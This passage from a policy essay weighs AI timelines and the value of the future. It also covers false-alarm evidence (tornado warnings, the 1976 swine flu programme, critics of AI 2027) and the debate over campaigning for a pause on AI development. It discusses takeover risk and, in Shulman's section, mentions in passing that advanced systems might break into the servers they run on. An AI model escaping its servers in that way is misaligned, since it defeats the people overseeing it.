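| Those people reflecting well and reaching good bargains with others | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| Value of the future, as the authors give it | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

Taylor's first row shows how they reasoned. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive lead over every other country and, if it gets one, a 22% chance of a coup. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead and, if it gets one, a roughly 50% chance that very few people end up holding power. Together these give a risk of about 24%, or a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes. By 2035, the American coup risk falls to 10% but China's chance of a decisive lead rises to 30%, so the total risk barely changes.

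By Taylor's figures, the future is worth 1.29 times as much on 2035 timelines as on 2027 timelines. By MacAskill's, it is worth 1.54 times as much. Suppose a researcher could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if automation comes in 2035. She has more leverage on 2027 timelines only if she could cut the risk by more than 1.29 points if automation comes in 2027, using Taylor's figures, or 1.54 points using MacAskill's. If she also thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027, those thresholds for working on 2027 timelines double to 2.58 and 3.08 points.

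MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field, and can start at once, pass the test that leaves probability aside. If timelines are short, such people are in short supply. Money is harder to use, because it seems difficult to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively until new organisations have found and trained their staff. Funders also gain more from waiting. The effective altruism community, which includes many people who work on AI risk, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by between two and six. Slower progress might also give funders a long period in which they could pay for thousands of AI researchers. MacAskill and Taylor therefore advise funders to focus on 2035 and workers to focus on earlier dates. However, they wrote when the end of 2027 was nearly two years away,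 and someone who passed their test in January 2026 may fail it a year later.

They think humanity is more likely to avoid a takeover if AI comes late, so they tentatively recommend planning for 2045 to people trying to improve a future without one. They do not know whether such people could achieve more or less by then.

#### How far to trust the figures

The authors call their work a rough research note and many of the inputs "illegible guesses". They had expected the future to look better the later AI arrived, but changed their minds when they saw how much China's growing chance of leading mattered. They say the same exercise on another day could easily have ranked 2027 first. (Taylor's four figures for 2045 also multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 reported.) They mainly want readers to take away the method, which is to ask what survival would be worth as well as how much one can raise its chances.

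Most of the advantage of 2035 comes from the two least certain rows, which concern whose values will shape the far future and how well those people will reason. MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about the latter. Without those rows, the ratios fall from 1.29 and 1.54 to about 1.04 and 1.06. The estimate also assumes that nearly all the value lies in near-best futures. For a reader who mainly wants people to survive, the future is worth about the same whichever of the three dates AI arrives, and the test for working on the 2027 scenario becomes much easier to pass.

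Even so, ratios of this size can change a close decision. Suppose the adviser's units had measured only reductions in takeover risk. Her net loss of 2 units in the late case would become 2.58 on Taylor's figures and 3.08 on MacAskill's, raising the break-even probability from 33% to 39% or 44%. Her forecast of 40% would then justify immediate action if she used Taylor's figures, but not if she used MacAskill's.

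### Whether long-term work can wait

According to the option-value argument, people should prepare for early AI first and turn to other work if they are still here in 2030. If AI arrives late, there will still be time for long-term work, but if it arrives early, only work done now will count. Forethought notes that even if AI is late, short-timeline work builds a research community that can move on to other problems.

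This works for tasks that take the same effort whenever someone does them. As Delaney acknowledges, it fails for tasks whose steps must be done in order. Suppose AI arrives in 2037 and a treaty needs eight years, because governments must agree on what to limit before they can agree on how to check it. Diplomats who start in 2027 finish in 2035, two years before AI arrives. If they spend four years on emergency measures first, they finish in 2039, two years too late.

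Ord gave Wiblin (2026) an example of why such work is slow. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their fleets of nuclear bombers, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Eventually someone thought of sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces on the runway for spy planes to photograph. Ord thinks people find such solutions only after working on a problem for a long time, and complains that many who call an AI treaty impossible to verify have thought about it for less than a day.

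Coalitions and careers also benefit from an early start. In his article for the Global Priorities Project, Ord estimated that an hour spent on building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later, because recruits bring in more recruits. Someone who enters a ministry in 2031 instead of 2027 will have four years less seniority in 2037, and working harder in 2036 won't make up for it. Ord also singled out political influence as worth building early, because its holder can use it on whatever turns out to matter most.

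AI may arrive before long-term work pays off, which is why Ord took 20% off the value of a book. According to the summary of his interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he thinks the loss on a five-year project could be as high as 50%, and that the project would still be worth doing if it were otherwise ten times as valuable as the alternatives. He accepts that neglect makes immediate work more valuable. If neglect tripled the value of that work, the five-year project would have to be roughly four to six times as good to compete.

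Doing the urgent work first is hardest to justify when it puts someone's reputation at risk. A technical researcher who spends 2027 on emergency measures can return to long-term questions in 2030 with her skills intact, but an adviser whose forecast has failed may not have regained her credibility by then. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt wanted more work on the possibility that AI would arrive early, but warned that if the effort grew too large and seemed too confident, it might "look silly" when AI failed to arrive on schedule, and make it harder to get attention for work on AI arriving later. He thought people could guard against this but did not explain how.

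### Which political work gains and which loses

Delaney thinks the reasons for favouring short timelines are somewhat stronger overall, and suggests planning for the date by which one gives AI roughly a 30% chance of having arrived. That date falls soon after January 2029 on the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord divided by presidential term, and between 2031 and 2038 on Ord's own forecast. Only someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecasts would plan for 2027.

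As that date moves closer, some kinds of political work gain value and others lose it.

| Political work | Effect of shorter timelines | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policies inside AI companies | Gains | Today's leaders will probably still lead, and they can act without a new law (Delaney, Forethought) |
| Detailed plans that use existing techniques | Gains | Officials could use them at once (Forethought) |
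| Work with the US government | Changes little | It matters on nearly every timeline (Delaney) |
| Support for candidates for state or junior national office | Loses | They need years to reach more influential posts (Forethought) |
| Policy in China and in middle powers | Loses | These countries matter more if AI is late (Delaney) |
| A European or international alternative to American AI | Loses almost everything | Pointless if AI is two years away, perhaps the most important project if it is ten (Ord) |
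| Outreach to students | Loses | Students need time to reach positions of influence (Forethought) |

Timelines affect what advocates should ask of the US government. If AI arrives soon, they have to persuade the people now in office, which favours proposals written to suit them, as Alex Lintz advised in January 2025. If it arrives in 2035, there will have been at least two more presidential elections. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people who take the later dates seriously should be less willing to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge. He also expects the range of politically acceptable regulation to be very different by then, especially if unemployment has reached double digits.

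The slow decade the adviser might ask for is unusual because it would change when AI arrives. On MacAskill and Taylor's figures, moving full automation from 2027 to the mid-2030s would seem to make the future 1.29 to 1.54 times as valuable, on top of any reduction in takeover risk. But some of that advantage comes from their assumption that if AI arrives late, it is because it was hard to build, and so it will also improve more slowly once it can do its own research. A law that delays AI gives institutions the extra years without making the technology harder to develop, so progress could still be very fast once the law lapses.

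## What false alarms do to credibility

In the two-period model, the adviser loses a share c of her later influence if her forecast fails. The 30% used for c was only an illustration, and nobody has measured c for AI forecasts. The closest evidence comes from tornado warnings, laboratory games about icy roads, a vaccination programme that the United States abandoned in 1976, and the short record of AI forecasts.

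### What the audience trusts

A committee might act on an adviser's advice because she is known for predicting well, understanding the technology, saying what she thinks, or being independent of both parties. If she says transformative AI will arrive before 2029 and it doesn't, some of these reputations will suffer more than others.

A false alarm will most directly damage an adviser's reputation as a forecaster, but her reputation for expertise may survive. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists, and sceptics bring up the remark when he talks about timelines. But he has a standing that few advisers share, including a Nobel Prize won in 2024, and politicians still want to hear what he thinks about the dangers of AI.

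Whether she keeps her reputation for honesty depends on what she said at the time. If she told the committee that the chance was 40%, the outcome she thought more likely has happened. If she believed 40% but said "by 2029" because it sounded more urgent, people will rightly conclude that she exaggerated. Audiences seem to care about the difference. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked Americans in areas with recent tornado warnings what a false alarm was. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that failed to happen as predicted. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them accused forecasters of lying. People who trusted their local forecasters also thought that false alarms were rarer. Neighbours may therefore disagree about whether the same failed warning was an honest mistake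 or a lie.

After a false alarm, an adviser's reputation for political even-handedness depends less on the date she predicted than on the policy she used the prediction to support. Suppose she used her forecast to support a bill that only Democrats wanted. If the forecast has failed by 2029, a Republican committee member may decide that it was a pretext, while a Democrat on the same committee may conclude only that she is bad at predicting when things will happen.

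### The argument about crying wolf

In 2023, leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction, and governments began to take the subject seriously. Some people who shared the concern feared that this success had come too soon. If dangerous AI were still twenty years away, then by 2028 the catastrophe would not have happened, people would have useful new products, and the visible harms would be the everyday ones that AI ethics researchers had been describing all along. The 2023 warnings would look silly, and so would the politicians who had endorsed them. But the real danger might only then be approaching, and leaders who remembered the embarrassment would be harder to persuade again.

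Even if the worst hasn't happened by 2033, a warning from 2023 could gain credibility with some people while losing it with others. The usual reply to concerns about false alarms is that AI will keep improving in the meantime, and someone who watches machines take over one task after another is unlikely to think the warning was hysterical. But that person may also have used AI every day for ten years without seeing it do anything catastrophic, and she might conclude that the doomsayers had nearly deprived her of something good.

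Another defence is that AI safety advocates have raised few false alarms. The columnist Kevin Roose said at the *New York Times* DealBook Summit in December 2024 that people were starting to discount the advocates because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". But the advocates had rarely said that those systems would end the world. The 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause gave no date for a catastrophe. Hinton said that year that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, a forecast that can't be proved wrong before 2043. One writer on AI safety asked Twitter users for a specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had proved false, and nobody gave a clear example. That is weak evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many of them were on the writer's side.

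Some of the demands in the replies did look worse in hindsight. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, had proposed outside audits and other strict duties for models trained with as few as 10²³ calculations. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, and no disaster followed. A legislator who took a political risk to support the rule may see this as a failed prediction, even though demanding caution no more predicts disaster than buying fire insurance predicts fire. The adviser therefore can't fully protect herself by giving the slow decade a modest probability, because the committee will judge the size of her request as well as the wording of her forecast.

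The defence also weakens with time, because it rests largely on deadlines that haven't passed. If superintelligence hasn't arrived by 2035, someone who said in early 2025 that it would probably come within ten years will have to accept that the accusation is fair.

### Tornado warnings

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, which makes them useful for studying the effect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornado casualties between 1986 and 2004 with the share of false warnings in each area. After they controlled for other differences, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%.

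Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether anyone ignored warnings. Trainor and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by asking people, within a month of a warning, what they had done. Their regression implies that if a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

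However, nearly two-thirds of the respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although in most of these areas more than half of all warnings were false. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict what its residents thought it was, which is hard to explain. People could have learned from experience without being able to report what they had learned. But some other difference between the counties could also explain the behaviour, and the researchers urge caution.

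*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), a larger study, found no such effect. It surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States in four surveys and matched their answers to five years of county records. Neither the false-alarm ratio nor the number of tornado warnings predicted whether people had protected themselves. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where the weather service had observed none of the tornadoes it warned of, and residents in general still overestimated the warnings' accuracy. People who believed that false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

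These studies may never be reconciled, because counties differ in too many ways. I would be surprised if false alarms had no effect, but even in the studies that find one, many people still respond to a source that is wrong three times out of four.

Lim and colleagues cite research in which tornadoes that struck without warning also lowered trust in the weather service. Forecasters can avoid false alarms by issuing fewer warnings, but they will then miss more tornadoes. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have raised their threshold for a warning. On Simmons and Sutter's estimates, this change should have little effect on the number of deaths, because false alarms and short notice do about equal harm.

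### Putting a number on the warning

Laboratory experiments can vary the rate of false alarms while keeping everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), people decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) details an experiment with this design, analysing the choices of 354 students over 60 nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads bare on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was at least 20%. A computer program recommended salting at a 10% chance of frost for some students, and at 20%, 30% or 40% for others. Between 53% and 68% of its recommendations to salt were false alarms, with the lowest rate at the highest threshold.

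Raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to the students' trust, their decisions or how often they followed the advice. Showing them the probability of frost next to the advice worked better. With the threshold at 20%, it cut the average expected cost of a night from about $1,050 to $991, which closed nearly half the gap to the best possible result of $920. The students also followed the advice more often.

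Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, found something similar in a game where players could pay a fixed cost or risk a larger loss. Flat recommendations worked well when they matched what players would normally have done. When the recommended action was unusual, a stated probability was more persuasive, partly because false alarms did more damage to flat recommendations. Forecasts that gave both had most of the advantages of each. A decade of slower AI development is unusual, so the adviser should probably include her 40% estimate with the request.

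If her probability were lower, stating it could discourage action. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was still worth the money when the chance of frost was about 17–23%, but students who saw the probability salted less than those who saw only a temperature forecast. Toby Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years falls in that range. Stating the odds may therefore reduce both the credibility she loses in a false alarm and the chance that anyone acts. If it lowered c from 0.3 to 0.2 but halved G from 4 to 2, her break-even probability would stay at 33%.

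Forecasters don't seem to need to agree on a date to keep people's trust. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021), in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, showed 349 students pairs of snow forecasts and asked whether schools should close. Students rated their trust in a forecast at 3.51 out of 6 when it proved right and 2.40 when it proved wrong. Disagreement between the two forecasters did not significantly reduce trust, and it made the students more cautious. When a forecaster was wrong, students trusted it slightly more if the other had disagreed. AI researchers who publish conflicting timelines may worry that they look confused, but agreeing on a date that proves wrong could hurt their credibility more.

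### From many warnings to one

The scale starts at 1, so the fall from 3.51 to 2.40 is a loss of 44%. If the adviser used 0.44 for c, her break-even probability would rise from 33% to 46%, so with a forecast of 40% she should wait. But the students were rating a forecast they had just seen fail. The committee will be deciding years later whether to read another memo, and by then some of its members will have left.

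The weather studies also concern sources that issue many warnings. Residents of a tornado-prone county can learn how often the siren is wrong, whereas the committee may hear only one forecast of transformative AI from this adviser. If that forecast fails, her false-alarm ratio is 100%, but that is almost no evidence of her skill, since an event to which a good forecaster gives a 40% chance should fail to occur six times in ten.

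Acting on the adviser's forecast would demand far more than spending twenty minutes in a basement. Hurricane evacuation is a better comparison because it can take several days and a lot of a family's money. LeClerc cites field research in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again. He also cites research on driver warnings in which drivers tolerated false alarms better when they could see what had caused them. An adviser who can explain in 2029 why AI progress slowed may therefore keep more of her audience than one who avoids the subject.

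Political warnings differ from weather warnings mainly in that they have opponents. Nobody gains much by reminding people that last month's weather siren was a false alarm, but a company that wants to avoid regulation has a strong reason to keep bringing up a failed AI forecast. False alarms about AI could therefore damage credibility more than the weather research suggests.

### The 1976 swine flu programme

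The swine flu case is closer to the adviser's problem because officials had to decide on an expensive national measure by a deadline with very little evidence. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructed the decision for Joseph Califano, who became Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare in January 1977.

In January 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey began to fall ill. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight march and died. On 12 February the laboratory of the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) reported that he and three others had caught swine flu. Experts believed that a related virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans. Nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies specific to swine flu. Many specialists also believed, on what Neustadt and Fineberg call scanty evidence, that a pandemic came every decade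 or so and that the next was nearly due.

On the other side, there had been four confirmed cases and one death, in a man who had marched through the night with flu. No laboratory test could show how deadly the virus was. Almost every expert CDC director David Sencer consulted thought a pandemic was less likely than not.

In a memorandum of March 1976, Sencer gave his superiors two weeks to decide. Manufacturers needed a quick answer because they had to buy eggs to grow the vaccine in, but the decision to vaccinate the whole population could have waited until the vaccine existed. In *Reflections*, the last chapter of their study, Neustadt and Fineberg criticise Sencer for combining the two decisions under one deadline. President Gerald Ford announced the programme that month, and Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate everyone by December.

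Sencer and Theodore Cooper, the department's senior health official, refused to put a number on the chance of a pandemic because they thought a guess would be unprofessional. So when months passed without another outbreak, Ford had no estimate to revise. Cooper could still truthfully tell him in July, as in March, that a pandemic was possible.

The epidemiologist Reuel Stallones later described the reasoning as a table with four boxes, based on whether a pandemic came and whether there was a vaccination programme. Only a pandemic without a programme would do avoidable harm to public health, and the other three outcomes were acceptable. In terms of the two-period model, the officials had set cV to zero. They assumed a false alarm would do them no harm, so they should act at any probability of a pandemic.

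The false alarm did hurt the officials. Disputes over legal liability delayed the first injections until 1 October. On 16 December the government suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis and is sometimes fatal. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the pandemic never came. Califano replaced Sencer in February 1977. When Neustadt and Fineberg interviewed the officials and their scientific advisers more than a year later, some people's voices still cracked when they talked about it.

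The damage varied by audience. Neustadt and Fineberg thought the effect on the general public was small and might even have been positive, since millions of people had heard of flu vaccination for the first time, though they admitted that nobody had good data. Members of Congress, journalists and medical academics, the audience to which the adviser's committee belongs, overwhelmingly remembered a "fiasco" or a "disaster".

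Even there, the loss was not total. Within two months of the suspension, another strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home. The only vaccine against it also contained the swine flu vaccine, but Califano took the experts' advice and released it for people at high risk. The programme had other benefits of the kind represented by b in the model, including the best system the country had yet had for detecting side effects.

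A failed forecast alone probably damages credibility less than this case suggests. If the vaccine had been harmless, or if the government had stockpiled it and waited for a second outbreak, Sencer might have had little to explain. He lost credibility because he asked for a costly measure that hurt people. An adviser who persuades the committee to slow AI for a decade would face a similar risk if AI turned out to be harmless and the delay held back useful medicines. If the committee turns her down, her mistake will do much less harm to everyone else.

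### Fear of nuclear war

Campaigners against nuclear weapons have warned of catastrophe since 1945, sometimes giving dates, and it has not happened. In December 1960 the novelist and former government scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that some nuclear bombs would certainly go off within ten years. Critics still quote him, but the cause survived the failed forecast. Governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and in June 1982 as many as a million people marched in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons.

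Public concern about nuclear weapons seems to have risen and fallen more with visible events than with whether anyone's predictions came true. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew quickly after 1958, shrank after the partial test ban of 1963 and revived around 1980, when NATO planned to station new missiles in Europe.

Most campaigners also described a continuing danger rather than an approaching date. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has moved its Doomsday Clock in both directions. It stood at seven minutes to midnight in 1947, seventeen minutes in 1991 and 89 seconds in January 2025. Because the clock doesn't predict when a disaster will happen, a year without one can't prove it wrong. This protects the *Bulletin*'s credibility, but it also makes the clock of little use to an official deciding whether to act this year or in five years.

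AI campaigners can copy Snow's wording, but their circumstances are different. People already knew that nuclear weapons existed and had seen what they did to Hiroshima, so they could think Snow's date foolish without doubting that the bombs would explode if used. Many people who doubt the predicted dates for transformative AI also doubt that it can exist, so a missed date gives them a reason to dismiss the danger as well.

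A warning that helps prevent a disaster can later look like a false alarm. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Few systems failed on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the "millennium bug" had been a panic. If an adviser persuades a committee to slow AI development for a decade and this prevents harm, the committee may remember only that she predicted harm that didn't happen.

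### AI 2027 and its critics

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional American company whose AI becomes a superhuman programmer in early 2027, takes over the company's research that summer and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending the AI kills almost everyone by about 2030, and in the other the company slows down in time. A footnote on the front page said the authors' median forecasts were already somewhat later.

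In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many users. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, because the leading models performed similarly and none had begun to improve itself rapidly. His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and that events had effectively disproved it. In November, after Daniel Kokotajlo said that his own forecast was now around 2030, Krishnan suggested renaming the scenario *AI 2027*.

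Sacks's criticism came too early to count against the scenario, which predicted unreliable AI agents in mid-2025 and rapid self-improvement in 2027. Krishnan's second point was fairer, because the group had chosen its own title and soon afterwards pushed its forecast for automated coding back by several years.

The group then moved its dates earlier during 2026, and by November it again expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the year in the original scenario. Anyone who had dismissed the group in 2025 because its timeline had moved later now had a reason to reconsider, though the scenario could still prove wrong over the next year.

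Experiments suggest that forecasters should revise openly. Su and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters lose much less trust by changing their forecasts than by getting the outcome wrong. But the participants in those experiments had no political reason to treat a revision as an admission of error. If a group moves its timeline later and then earlier, officials can say that it follows the evidence or that it will believe anything, depending on whether they are sympathetic or hostile to it.

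It is hard to tell how much influence the group lost in 2025. The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety in January, before the scenario came out, and Sacks and Krishnan already opposed the policies the group wanted. Losing credibility with people who were never going to act matters little. It would matter more if Sacks and Krishnan's comments had persuaded undecided members of Congress, but nobody seems to have measured that.

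The episode reveals a gap in the two-period model, which counts the harm a false alarm does to the adviser only if AI arrives late. Critics can declare the forecast wrong whenever progress slows, even if AI then arrives on time, and she may lose influence just when she needs it. If that loss were worth 1 unit in the early case, G would fall from 4 to 3 and the break-even probability would rise from 33% to 40%, which equals her forecast.

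### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasts that underestimated AI progress have attracted less ridicule than false alarms. In 2021 the Berkeley statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The forecasters expected a score of about 13%, but the best model scored 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, put the chance at 2.3%, and AI specialists put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Todd's review of more recent forecasts found that forecasters outside the AI companies also tended to underestimate progress.

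The forecasters who wrongly predicted that nothing dramatic would happen lost little credibility, partly because such forecasts rarely have a famous author or a set date when journalists can check them. An adviser who told a committee in 2026 that there was plenty of time would lose more credibility if AI transformed the economy in 2028.

LeClerc's road-salting experiment shows that cautious advice can be trusted and still have no effect. The program with the 40% threshold gave the fewest false alarms, and students rated it at least as trustworthy as any other version. But it failed to recommend salt on 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and its advice had no measurable influence. Students' choices matched the advice no more often than the choices of people without advice would have matched it by chance. An adviser could likewise have a good reputation and no effect on what the committee does.

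## Whether early campaigns use up political capital or build it

The two-period model penalizes the adviser for asking too early only if her forecast fails. But the request itself may weaken her position much sooner. If she asks a committee in 2026 for a decade of slower AI development, its members might be tired of the subject by the time the danger is plain to everyone, or they might have grown used to the idea.

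### A stock that runs down, or support that grows

Two days after his re-election in November 2004, President George W. Bush told reporters that he had earned political capital and intended to spend it. He used much of it to promote a plan to let workers put some of their Social Security contributions into private accounts. Congress never voted on the plan, and Bush had much less influence by the end of 2005, though the Iraq war and Hurricane Katrina also reduced his support. His phrase implies that political capital is a stock that every demand draws down and a failed demand wastes. On that view, people who expect a crisis should save as much of it as they can.

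In *AI coordination needs clear wins* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that people who use their influence successfully gain more of it rather than using it up, because others start to see them as able to get things done. He cites research on US presidents, whose victories in Congress tend to lead to further victories. If he is right, a movement that saves its influence for one major campaign will have less of it by then than if it had won smaller campaigns first.

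The evidence from presidents doesn't establish that early wins help produce later ones, because a president with popular policies and a large majority will win both early and later votes anyway. Hubinger's argument is also about winning, and most early campaigns lose. He worried that AI safety advocates had so few clear wins, which is a reason to ask for things they can get. An adviser who agreed with him would probably start with the disclosure rules and leave the slow decade for later.

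Her decision can depend on which model she uses. In the first example of the two-period model, asking gains her 4 if AI arrives early and loses her a net 2 if it arrives late, so the break-even probability of early arrival is 33%. Suppose that, under the stock model, asking also uses up 1 unit of influence in both cases. Her gain falls to 3, her net loss rises to 3, and the break-even probability rises to 50%. If asking instead adds 1 unit in both cases, as under the growth model, the gain is 5, the net loss is 1, and the break-even probability is 17%. With a forecast of 40%, she should wait under the stock model and ask under the growth model.

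### Complement or substitute

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, asks whether campaigning for a pause now is a complement to campaigning for one at crunch time, so that each makes the other more effective, or a substitute for it. Crunch time is the period when it should be obvious that something extraordinary is happening.

His question matters more than the chance that an early campaign wins outright. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a pause at crunch time would be worth 40 units and an early pause only 10, and that a campaign now has a 2% chance of winning the early pause. The direct benefit is 0.2 units. If the campaign also raises the chance of a crunch-time pause from 20% to 22%, it adds another 0.8. If it lowers that chance to 18%, it does more harm than good. A drop of just half a percentage point would cancel the direct benefit, and nobody can measure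 the effect of a protest that precisely.

Alexander worried most about goodwill inside the AI companies. He imagined a meeting at which OpenAI's executives decide whether 10% or 20% of their AI workers should do safety research. They may choose the higher figure if they think of safety as something people they admire care about, and the lower one if they associate it with political enemies. Several new safety laws might not make up for the difference. He leaned towards supporting campaigns that achieve a lot relative to the goodwill they use up, and was most hopeful about laying the groundwork for a later campaign.

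This assumes that the executives' attitude depends heavily on what campaigners do. It may depend much more on what their own models do.

### Shulman's case for waiting

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman said that he would have supported the May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, but not the letter two months earlier that called for a six-month pause. He said the value of a pause depends on what happens during it. Once AI can automate AI research, progress may become extremely fast, and the systems may be able to break into the servers they run on. Having two years for safety work at that stage instead of two months could make an enormous difference. A six-month pause in 2023 would have allowed six months of work on much weaker systems.

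Anthropic's chief executive later made the same objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he says that slowing down in 2023 to study the dangers of AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. That may be true of laboratory work, but it is much less true of politics, because a government could have used the time to write laws and train inspectors without having a dangerous model to study.

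Shulman also expects a pause to be easier to win later, because clear evidence of spectacular capabilities will create political momentum. This depends on the evidence arriving in time to act on it.

Shulman also argues that if only the companies most worried about extinction pause, the least worried ones gain ground. He says the same of countries, especially since the 2023 letter would have restricted the training of large models but left everyone free to build chip factories and data centres. A careful leader that gives up its lead in 2023 won't have it at the critical stage, when it might need to spend an extra six months on safety. Shulman would prefer an international deal that controls the pace of progress. His second choice is a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to be careful, and he ranks a close race between companies as the worst outcome.

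Companies seem to agree with him about acting alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the industry was moving towards the view that it may soon need to slow down, but that no single laboratory could risk doing so alone. The premise looks weaker for countries. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and that its lead of a few months in research matters less. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and research. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to learn from. Both analyses are early attempts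 at a hard question, and because both concern a slowdown across the whole American industry, neither gives a single company much reason to stop.

The value of late time, the growth of evidence and the danger to careful companies don't by themselves make early *campaigning* a mistake. Two of these premises are about when a pause would be useful and what harm it could do, but a failed campaign doesn't cause a pause. Even a campaign that succeeded in 2023 would do no harm if people were equally willing to pause again in 2027. So Shulman also needs the stock model to be at least partly right. He claimed only that it was "possible" that an early pause would give up the opportunity for a later one.

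The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, then offered a simpler argument, which Shulman accepted: for any given level of public concern, people who are worried about AI should look for policies that greatly improve safety and provoke little opposition. Suppose a pause would add 3 units of safety and provoke 10 units of opposition, while outside audits would add 2 and provoke 2, and incident reporting would add 1 and provoke 1. Audits and reporting together would add as much safety as the pause, and advocates could still overcome 7 more units of opposition to other policies. Shulman said a pause would be "quite far down the list" of his requests to policymakers. He would rather ask for more work on making AI do what people intend, and for governments to be able to supervise companies and limit reckless corner-cutting.

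This is good advice when the benefits of safety measures add up. It fails if nothing short of a slowdown would be enough, as Lifland and colleagues believe, because several measures that face little opposition might not change the outcome. Opposition to a measure also changes over time. If company heads themselves begin asking for a slowdown, it could move up the list without becoming more useful.

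Shulman made an exception for a binding international agreement backed by all the great powers, which he called "much more suitable". Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, has said he later told her that he had meant to criticise unilateral pauses. PauseAI doesn't ask for a unilateral pause, so he and PauseAI disagree less about the goal than their supporters tend to assume. They still seem to disagree about how much to ask of policymakers before crunch time.

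### Elmore's reply

Elmore thinks that trying to time the demand for a pause is too clever to work, because nobody can reliably tell when the best moment has come, and somebody has to start asking for a pause well before one can happen. People need time to think about an unfamiliar idea, so if an AI system does something alarming, the public will call for a pause only if it already knows what a pause is and why it would help. She therefore expects her organisation's political capital to grow as it talks to more people, and rejects the idea that society will get only one chance.

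Someone else in the same online discussion added that a near-term pause is very unlikely unless the public comes to care much more about AI. If that happens, it may well be the moment Shulman wanted to wait for. A movement that asks too early will usually just be refused, and in the meantime it will have trained organisers and recruited supporters. On this argument, campaigners don't need to time their demand, because it is unlikely to be met before the public cares enough.

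This is a good answer to the fear of winning a pause too soon, but it is less convincing about the damage done by losing. In 1993 President Bill Clinton persuaded Democrats in the House of Representatives to vote for a broad tax on energy, measured in British thermal units, or BTUs. The Senate dropped it, and many of those Democrats lost their seats the following year. Politicians in Washington began to speak of being "BTU'd", meaning that they had taken a dangerous vote and got nothing for it. By 2022 the idea of taxing carbon was familiar, but when Congress finally passed a major climate law, it relied on subsidies rather than the kind of tax that had hurt House Democrats.

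PauseAI can keep campaigning through years of refusals, but a legislator who sponsors its bill has to face voters. If the adviser persuades one member of her committee to propose the slow decade and he is punished for it, she may find it hard to recruit another, even if the public has become more familiar with the idea.

### The two statements of 2023

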